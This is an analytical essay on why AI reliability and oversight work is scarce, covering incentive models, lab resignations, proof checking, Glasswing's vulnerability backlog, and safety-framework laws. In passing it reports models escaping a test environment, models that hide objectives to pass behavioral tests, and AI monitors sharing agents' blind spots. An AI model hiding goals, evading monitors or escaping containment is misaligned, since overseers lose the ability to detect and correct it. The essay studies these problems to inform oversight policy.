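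Gan keeps safety's share of computing power fixed, so companies that race harder take the extra computing power from what would have served customers. Competition in the model leaves less time for safety research, so a race can be harmful even when safety's share doesn't fall.

Gan also differs from Armstrong and colleagues on openness, concluding that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are but can't use their discoveries. They still have a lead to race for, and it feels less secure when they learn that a rival is close.

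### A race in the laboratory

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 participants in a simple two-player game. In each round, each player chose between "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

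The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. The researchers then explored the data and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Their odds of doing so were nearly twice as high in the fullest analyses. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

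Copying a rival's risks is what one would expect from the race models. However, every player faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. Players also bore the risks themselves, and a game between individuals leaves out the boards, customers and safety teams that influence a company's decisions.

### Resignations and closed teams

Some people who have worked at AI companies say that competition is making the companies reckless. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). He accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan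 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks that summer, but partly in response to a breach. A pause is easier to justify inside a company after a visible failure than before one, because nobody sees a failure that was prevented.

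Robinson's case is more informative about safety staff than Coxon's. According to Hopkins, Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Coxon therefore knew how fast the companies were moving, but the resignation doesn't show how they treat people who work on reliability. Robinson's job was much closer to that work. Hubinger's reply carries some weight because employees rarely gain anything by publicly criticizing their employer's preparations. But Anthropic could lack a plan either because it has put in too little effort or because the problem is very hard.

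Resignations are also a one-sided sample, because people who leave in protest attract attention, while satisfied employees seldom announce that they are staying. Those who leave quietly may have any number of reasons. A better test would compare how often safety and capability staff leave and whether the company replaces them.

Team closures can be misleading in a similar way. The end of OpenAI's superalignment team is fairly strong evidence that one long-term project lost out in the competition for resources. Yet Olson's later count reportedly included about 200 safety staff at OpenAI. When a company merges a safety team into its product groups, the staff may continue the work under other names or drop it to focus on the next release. Outsiders can't tell which from the announcement alone; they would need to know what the staff did before and after the merger.

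### Whether the work is simply harder

Researchers may also avoid reliability and oversight because the problems are harder and fewer look solvable. A developer can demonstrate a capability with examples of success, but demonstrating safety, as Navaie points out, requires showing that certain failures won't happen, even on untested inputs and when users try to cause them.

Hidden objectives are an extreme case. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no behavioral test can rule them out, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Researchers could look inside the model instead, but Seth and Sankarapu think interpretability isn't yet mature enough to settle the question on its own.

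Some researchers have already changed direction because their work proved difficult. Seth and Sankarapu describe how Google DeepMind shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models in detail to more practical uses of interpretability. Studies had found that an ambitious method for separating a model's internal activity into meaningful features often did worse on practical tasks than much simpler tools. Scientists ordinarily move away from methods that disappoint, but an outsider counting papers could easily mistake this for neglect.

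Some of the difficulty comes from lack of access. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent testers generally can't use this method on the leading models because companies don't give them the necessary access. The companies could grant it without any scientific advance.

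Difficulty and weak credit can each steer researchers away from reliability work. Suppose a researcher ranks projects by the chance of success multiplied by the credit for succeeding. A capability project with a 60% chance of success and a credit of 1 scores 0.6. A reliability project scores 0.3 if it has a 30% chance of success and the same credit, or a 60% chance and half the credit. Doubling the credit for reliability would make the two projects equally attractive in either case, but in the first case 70% of the reliability projects would still fail.

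Problems that people already know how to solve help distinguish between the two explanations. At a BP refinery in Ohio, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the wasteful burning of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. According to Repenning and Sterman, members of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years but believed they had no time or resources for improvements.

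Railway similarly extended its existing 48-hour undo to deletions made by programs only after the PocketOS deletion. It may have had reasons to let programs delete data immediately, because some software depends on that.

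## Whether the supply is too low, and by what standard

Weak credit, competition and hard problems can all keep reliability and oversight work scarce. A company decides how much to do by comparing the cost with its own gain, but whether the supply is too low depends on the gain to society as a whole, including the company. If one more check costs more than it saves the company but less than it saves society, the company has good reason to skip it, and society is worse off.

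### What another dollar of checking is worth

Suppose a product fails badly with probability p if its maker does no checking, and spending x on checking lowers that probability to p·exp(−kx). The number k says how effective the spending is. A failure costs everyone together an amount L, and the company bears a share s of it through repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. The company chooses x to make its own total cost as small as possible:

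x + s × L × p·exp(−kx).

It stops when another dollar of checking saves it only a dollar, which happens at x = ln(kspL)/k. For everyone together the whole loss counts, so the best amount is x = ln(kpL)/k. The company therefore underspends by

ln(1/s)/k.

If the company bears a fifth of the loss (s = 0.2) and each $1 million spent on checking removes about a tenth of the remaining risk (k = 0.1 per $1 million), the shortfall is about $16 million. The table also uses a 20% chance of failure if no checking is done and a loss of $1 billion.

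| | No checking | Company's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on checking | $0 | $13.9 million | $30.0 million |
| Chance of failure | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Spending plus expected loss | $200 million | $63.9 million | $40.0 million |

Spending the extra $16 million would prevent $40 million of expected losses. The company would receive only $8 million of that saving, so it would lose money by doing what is best overall.

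The shortfall does not depend on p or L, so two companies with the same s and k underspend by the same amount even if one company's failures are ten times as costly. A company always accepts a chance of failure that is 1/s times the best level, or five times in this example.

The formula holds only if the company does some checking. With these values of s and k, a company does none when its expected loss without checking, pL, is below $50 million. Checking is worthwhile for society as a whole once pL passes $10 million. At $30 million, the company spends nothing but should spend $11 million. Below $10 million, the right amount is nothing, so a company with no safety staff may be spending correctly.

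The share s can even exceed one. When a failure drives customers to a rival, the rival gains the business the company loses, so the company's loss may exceed the net loss to everyone combined. The company then has a reason to check too much. Anyone who claims that a kind of checking is undersupplied needs to explain why s is low for that kind.

### Third parties, shared tools and uninformed buyers

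The most familiar reason is harm to people outside the transaction, such as PocketOS's customers. Lawsuits can make a company pay for such harm, but not when the harm is spread thinly over many people or nobody can trace its cause. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can pay, so a company worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage bears at most a tenth of it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the same conclusion with a model of many companies that use AI agents. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Each company bears a fraction of the damage its unchecked agents do, and that fraction corresponds to s. Whenever the fraction is below one, companies check less than a planner would choose, and their checking approaches zero as the fraction does.

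Companies can also underspend on tools that their rivals could use for free, even if every company bears all the losses it causes. Suppose a set of safety tests would cost $5 million to build and would save each of ten companies $1 million. The tests would be worth twice their cost, but no company would build them alone. A firm that can charge for access avoids this problem, which is partly why some testing businesses make money. It is harder to charge for a published method or an open-source library.

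Sometimes one user gains enough to pay anyway. Lean FRO, which develops the proof checker Lean, lists a donation from Harmonic, an AI company whose mathematical system Aristotle relies on Lean. Competitors such as Axiom benefit from Lean too. When companies don't share, they can also do too much work instead of too little. If each of the ten companies could build a cruder set of tests for $800,000, all ten might do so. Together they would spend $8 million on ten mediocre sets when $5 million would have bought one good one. Anyone measuring attention by counting papers, staff or dollars would mistake this waste for a healthy amount.

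Supply can also be too low when buyers themselves bear the harm, because they may be unable to judge quality. Suppose a carefully checked agent is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to supply, while a careless one is worth $40 and costs $30. If buyers can't tell them apart and 40% of agents are careful, an agent is worth $64 on average. No buyer will pay the $70 that a careful seller needs, so careful sellers leave and only careless agents remain. Each sale then creates $10 of value instead of the $30 a careful agent would have created. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car, and Catalini and colleagues expect one to develop for AI agents.

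The remedy depends on which of these problems exists. Giving buyers better information would do little for people who never bought the product, and making companies pay for damage wouldn't by itself get ten of them to share the cost of a test.

### Why checking could fall behind automation

Catalini and colleagues also argue that the problem will grow, because AI makes it cheaper to do work faster than it makes it cheaper to check. They arrange all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each task two costs:

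- The cost to automate is i/K, where K combines computing power with reusable knowledge.
- The cost to verify is w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's stock of experience.

The waiting time t varies widely. A compiler finds some programming errors in milliseconds, while an investment in a young company may take years to prove good or bad. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour reading, because someone remains responsible for an undetected error until it surfaces.

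Companies automate a task when the cost to automate is below the wage w. People can afford to check it when the cost to verify is below a budget B. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share people can afford to check. In this example, people can afford to check 40% of tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard, and the wage is 1:

| K | Worth automating | Affordable to check | Gap | Automated but not affordable to check |
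|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 40% | −10 points | 18% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 60 points | 60% |

In the top row, the gap is negative, but 18% of tasks are still cheap to automate and too expensive to check, because agents don't yet do many of the tasks that people could check. Catalini and colleagues therefore see the danger in the quantity shown in the last column.

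The gap widens because of what they assume about each side. Computing power grows without limit, but experience grows only as people work. In their model, experience settles at the level

S = (routine work + deliberate practice)/d,

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If people learned only from routine work and agents took over half of it, S would halve and the cost of checking would double. This resembles the concern of MATS Research's interviewees that junior jobs are disappearing. Expert wages can make matters worse. If pay rises faster than experience, a better expert takes less time but costs more per check.

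The most important assumption in Catalini and colleagues' model is that an AI checker shares many of the agent's blind spots, and that the resulting penalty is large. Without this assumption the gap could close, because in their model the cost of AI checkers falls as computing power grows, just as the cost of automation does. They don't estimate the penalty, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that could turn out to be small.

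Some of the scarcity also follows from their definition of verification. When a check becomes automatic, such as a test that a program runs, they reclassify it as ordinary production, so "verification" covers only the checks that still need human judgment.

The gap also doesn't measure undersupply directly. If checking a task would cost more than all the harm it could prevent, leaving the task unchecked is correct. The shortage consists of tasks where companies set B too low because other people bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues give good reasons to expect more such tasks as agents take on longer and vaguer assignments, and AISI's finding that systems are becoming harder to monitor supports the same expectation, but the model can't show how many there are.

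### Checked proofs and unrepaired software

Catalini and colleagues name mathematical proofs as a field where checking is easy. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Few human referees could have read 722 papers in a month. A computer can check a formal proof of any length, so in this field computing power can both produce the work and check it.

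People still have to confirm that Lean has checked the right statement. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean would accept the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, and some of that code proves substantial intermediate results.

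For the hardest subjects, reading the formal statement is a big job. Axiom's system has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The definitions are still far shorter than the proof, so people have far less left to check.

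AI has also made formal checking available to mathematicians who don't specialize in it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. Taylor uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, its large shared library of verified mathematics. Mathlib is the kind of free tool that companies have too little reason to build, and people had built it before there were AI systems that depended on it.

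Software security has gone differently. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let outside partners use its models to find and repair software flaws. Part of the project reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the figures that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck drew from Anthropic's public records:

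| Status on November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| of which duplicates | 1,654 |
| of which withdrawn | 419 |
| of which not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| of which reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| of which marked fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September. Anthropic was already "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which reported that staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

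Anthropic then began letting maintainers request findings that no person had reviewed. This moves the checking to maintainers, who have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, Poireault reports. If each report took a maintainer four hours, clearing the 4,866 outstanding reports would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

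The repair figures make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The count had also risen to 629 confirmed repairs by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though some of the increase may come from late record-keeping. Not every flaw is worth an urgent repair. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two.

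According to EconoTimes' headline, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it employs the engineers and would suffer from a break-in. An "issue" may be far more trivial than a vulnerability in someone else's software, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Still, they fit the idea that repairs happen faster when the organization that benefits from them also pays for them.

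In the mathematics release, OpenAI's own computers did most of the checking. In Glasswing, Anthropic pays for the search and maintainers do much of the remaining work, while everyone who uses the software benefits. Repairs are also harder to check than proofs, because a patch has to close the hole without breaking anything that users rely on. Another hundred hours of a good maintainer's time could now help a lot, while another 10,000 findings would help very little. "Security work" is therefore too broad a category to call undersupplied, because the shortage is in the capacity to act on flaws rather than in the search for them.

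Work with no equivalent of Lean often lacks even simple aids to checking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research, mostly in computing. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Publishing a seed takes almost no effort, so the effort involved can't explain why developers leave it out. The benefit goes mainly to other people, so the omission fits the account of undersupply, but it could also be simple neglect.

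### How much to spend on catastrophic risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, attempts a direct estimate for the most extreme harm, human extinction. Jones starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000).

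That would be the value of removing the risk completely. To allow for spending that only reduces it, Jones uses a formula much like the one for the company above:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−ax).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and a is the effectiveness of spending. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, φ is one half, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable risk. Jones finds that the optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

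Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk drawn evenly from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for most of the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1%.

The zeros come from cases in which the risk is small or spending does little about it. By Jones's approximate test, the first dollar is worth spending if the product of three numbers is above one: the share of removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

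A government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation describes the real world, and that budget should reflect both the chance that spending is very valuable and the chance that it is useless. So the 33.1% isn't the probability that doing nothing is the sensible policy, and the 8.1% isn't a recommended budget.

One percent of US GDP is around $290 billion a year, hundreds of times the wiki's estimate of world spending on AI safety. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, the GDP figure would still be tens of times larger. On these assumptions, much more spending would be justified. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, without giving special weight to people in the distant future.

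But Jones's figure is a poor guide to the right size of a research field. It rests on an analogy with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans "spent" about 4% of GDP, mostly by giving up economic activity. Slowing down AI and accepting lower growth could count as spending in the same way. The result also depends on a guess about how effective the money would be. If spending a year's GDP removed 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best level of spending would fall from 15.8% to 7.2%. Extinction is also only one of the harms that oversight might prevent, and most reliability work has nothing to do with it. The estimate therefore supports spending more on preventing catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that companies do too little routine work such as regression testing.

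### The case against undersupply

Customers already pay for reliability. A company that uses an agent to issue refunds will notice within weeks if the agent often sends the wrong amount, and the company can switch to a competitor. The seller then bears nearly all the cost of its failures. With s at 0.9, the shortfall in the earlier example drops from $16 million to about $1 million. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes reliability and security concerns as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. If so, companies that solve these problems stand to earn a lot of money, and the fall in hallucination rates over the past year suggests some are trying.

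This argument succeeds for frequent failures that buyers can see and that mainly hurt them. It is weaker for rare failures, which a customer may not encounter until after signing a long contract. It mostly fails for oversight, because the people who benefit from catching a dangerous request or a sabotaged experiment are often not customers, and customers may prefer a product that interrupts them less. Bengio and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and call for stronger incentives to use them. Some preventable incidents may not be worth preventing, but measures such as limiting what an agent may delete are usually cheap.

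Perhaps AI will make checking so cheap that incentives hardly matter. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a widely used data-compression program, into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Ordinary testing can't do that. In the earlier example, making checking ten times as effective cuts the shortfall from $16 million to $1.6 million. It also cuts the chance of failure that the company accepts from 5% to 0.5%, although the company still bears only a fifth of the loss. Technical progress can therefore remove much of the shortfall even if incentives stay the same.

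This reply is strong wherever someone can write down what a correct result is. With a compression program, for example, decompressing a file must give back the original. Much reliability work is similar, including checks on payments, data formats and permissions. But oversight often means deciding whether an agent did what people wanted when nobody wrote that down, and the checker is then usually another AI model with some of the same weaknesses.

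If an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks and a checker catches nine errors out of ten, 1% of tasks contain an undetected error. But if the checker misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spots, and catches nine in ten of the rest, 5.5% of tasks do. An operator who trusted the first calculation would think the system more than five times safer than it is. There is some evidence that this danger is real. Ding and colleagues recount that the developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, couldn't reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones make better judges. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, which makes it hard for people to check the oversight itself. An imperfect AI monitor that reads everything may still be better than a person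 who reads almost nothing, but how much better depends on how often the monitor and the agent make the same mistakes.

A more practical objection is that there may be no good projects for extra money to fund. Employers in the field report a lack of people who can supervise research, and money has little effect in Jones's simulations with zero spending. If another $10 million would fund only weak projects, the present amount could be right for now, even if it looks small.

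This objection is weaker for reliability work, which has a stock of known repairs waiting to be done. For example, paying maintainers to work through the confirmed, serious reports in Glasswing's backlog requires no new science, and publishing seeds and run records is easier still. Research on overseeing very capable systems has no such list, so the objection is strong there. Doubling that budget in a single year would probably waste a good part of the money. The objection weakens over five or ten years, because steady funding would also train supervisors, and today's shortage of them may result from earlier underspending. Anthropic seems to expect the capacity to make repairs to grow quickly. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before it publishes serious flaws from 90 days to 30, partly because models can now help write the fixes.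 The company acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will send a patch with its reports where possible.

The last objection is that some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also makes AI more capable, so companies need no encouragement to invest in it. Whether more of this work would be good also depends on any harm the added capability causes. If a method prevents $10 million of harm but brings forward a dangerous capability that causes $4 million of harm, its net benefit is $6 million. Spending $7 million on it would be a mistake, although it would seem worthwhile if we counted only the harm prevented.

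The overlap is large for consistency, since an agent that stops failing at random also completes more tasks. Companies will pay for that work without outside help, and people who worry about the speed of AI progress have some reason not to subsidize it. The overlap is small for audit logs, deletion delays and monitors. OpenAI's monitoring system adds to the company's computing costs without making the model better at its task. A company that skips monitoring saves money immediately, while other people bear part of the added risk. Good monitoring may still help capability indirectly by making a company willing to release an agent it would otherwise have withheld. That gives the company a reason to buy enough monitoring to justify the release, but not necessarily enough to protect everyone the agent could harm.

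## What happens when the incentives are changed

If weak incentives keep reliability and oversight work scarce, people should do more of it when the incentives improve. Legislators, conference organizers and AI companies have all tried changing the incentives. These changes are only rough tests of the explanation because none was a controlled experiment. The share of conference papers about safety was already rising steeply before any of the laws below took effect, so more of this work might have appeared anyway.

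### Laws that require safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers use safety frameworks to set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what they will do if it is. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to help them comply with its AI Act.

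| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published in 2025 | Signatories keep a framework, review it at least yearly and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Large developers publish a framework and follow it; they publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
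| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers register and publish a framework; all frontier developers publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Covers the same three subjects |

According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

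In principle, a law could discourage developers from withholding results by requiring them all to run the same test and publish the result. But SB 53 leaves each company to write its own framework, so buyers still can't easily compare companies.

Companies were publishing frameworks before any law required them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers did so after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. According to a passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the major developers had already made this an industry practice. The existence of a framework is therefore poor evidence that the law worked.

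Documents written for the law are better evidence. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, in addition to the Preparedness Framework it had already adopted voluntarily. Anthropic published four versions of a Frontier Compliance Framework between December 2025 and July 2026, and Zhu notes that its promise to explain changes within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word. These documents would probably not exist without the law, so companies did respond to the new duty.

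It is harder to tell whether companies also test more. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess how the European, Californian and South Korean rules would affect how companies handle risk.

### Whether mandates produce paperwork instead of checking

A company can comply with a disclosure law by writing a document and changing nothing else. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has done something close to this (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its new framework, OpenAI promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

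OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't cover loss of control, which had become a pressing subject after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July. OpenAI may have made the missing assessments privately.

SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing power every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone gives a large developer little reason to run an expensive test, though bad publicity and a state investigation may matter more.

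The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because they choose their own rules and must then follow them. Zhu provides the best evidence on whether this is happening. The study traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. For each material change, it assessed whether the commitment became stronger or weaker and whether a reader could learn of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

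Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI speeding up research substantially ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024. The new version drops the number and refers only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, including new commitments:

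- The company's account identified 140, or 36%.
- It mentioned the general subject of another 134, or 34%, without the direction or substance of the change.
- It left out the remaining 118, or 30%.

Zhu calls the combined share of the last two groups the silent revision rate, which is 64%. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, with silent revision rates of 70% and 52%.

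The rate rose from 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 to 67% in the five after it, when it should have fallen if SB 53's duty to justify changes had improved disclosure. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the two groups cover different companies, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, so there is no sign yet that the law has led companies to promise less than they otherwise would.

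These figures depend on fine judgments. Zhu and several AI models did all the coding, and the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change. The findings pointed in the same direction when different models did the coding. Splitting a document into many small commitments also raises the rate, because companies tend to describe changes by theme. The rate falls to 49% when counted by section.

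Only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release, according to a study cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). Regulating a product doesn't by itself ensure that anyone monitors its performance. Drug rules, by contrast, specifically require companies to keep tracking side effects after approval, and aviation authorities certify aircraft independently instead of relying on the manufacturer's assurances.

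There is also a good case for the paperwork. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had written down what it would do, and SB 53 made breaking such a promise a possible legal violation rather than just an embarrassment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. On this view, the documents are a first step. The report calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

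Governments have begun to build the capacity to check AI companies. In September, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the July breach and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire the same month (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The public will see little of what New York regulators learn, because the state's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports.

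A law could also require the checking itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can confirm that safeguards work as described. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their value to outsiders depends on what they may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares options ranging from complete secrecy to a rating standardized across companies. If evaluators may announce only that a review took place, the public can't tell what they found or whether the company fixed it.

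A more modest change that would address Zhu's findings is for companies to publish a redline, a copy of the new framework with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two. A company can produce a redline in minutes, and readers don't have to trust the company's description of what it changed.

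### Conference rules

Conferences have tried to reward neglected kinds of work by giving them separate tracks. NeurIPS opened one for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and ICML opened one in 2024 for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new result. In the NeurIPS track, a paper that describes a careful set of tests competes with similar papers and doesn't have to impress reviewers who are looking for a new method.

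If the old standards were discouraging this work, submissions should rise once a track opens. But a rise alone would prove little, because submissions can grow without a separate track. ICLR's submissions on datasets and benchmarks, for example, grew rapidly as an ordinary subject category in the main program. A new track can also attract papers that would have gone to the main program anyway, so a fair comparison has to combine submissions to the track and the main program, and measure their growth against growth at conferences that made no such change.

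The growth at ICLR does not fit the incentive explanation well, at least for benchmarks. Researchers wrote far more benchmark papers under the ordinary rules, and the acceptance rate for those papers held up. But benchmarks also include harder tests for new models, so the increase may have little to do with reliability.

Conferences can also enforce a standard directly. For its 2026 conference, ICLR looked for references to papers that don't exist, a common sign that an author had used a language model carelessly:

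1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Because the software raised many false alarms, area chairs reviewed what it had flagged.
3. The program chairs checked the flagged references again by hand, so at least three people looked at each paper concerned.
4. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed inventions without further review, and let authors appeal.

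ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for violations of all kinds, an unusually high number that it attributes partly to the reference check. The organizers were gentler with reviews that appeared to come entirely from a language model. They ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews but only alerted area chairs, because detectors make mistakes and some reviewers use language models responsibly.

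The paperwork objection is stronger when compliance is hard to check. ICLR could enforce its rule against citing nonexistent papers because anyone can check whether a paper exists. A reproducibility checklist, like a safety framework, is harder to check, because an author can tick a box in seconds but a reviewer would have to rerun the experiment to confirm the answer. It will be clearer whether authors have become more careful when ICLR repeats the reference check on later submissions.

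### Liability and insurance

Disclosure laws leave companies free to decide how much checking to do, but liability can make them pay more of the losses that result from doing too little. In the earlier example, a company that bore a fifth of a $1 billion loss spent $13.9 million on checking and accepted a 5% chance of failure. If courts made it bear three fifths of the loss, it would spend $24.9 million and accept a 1.7% chance.

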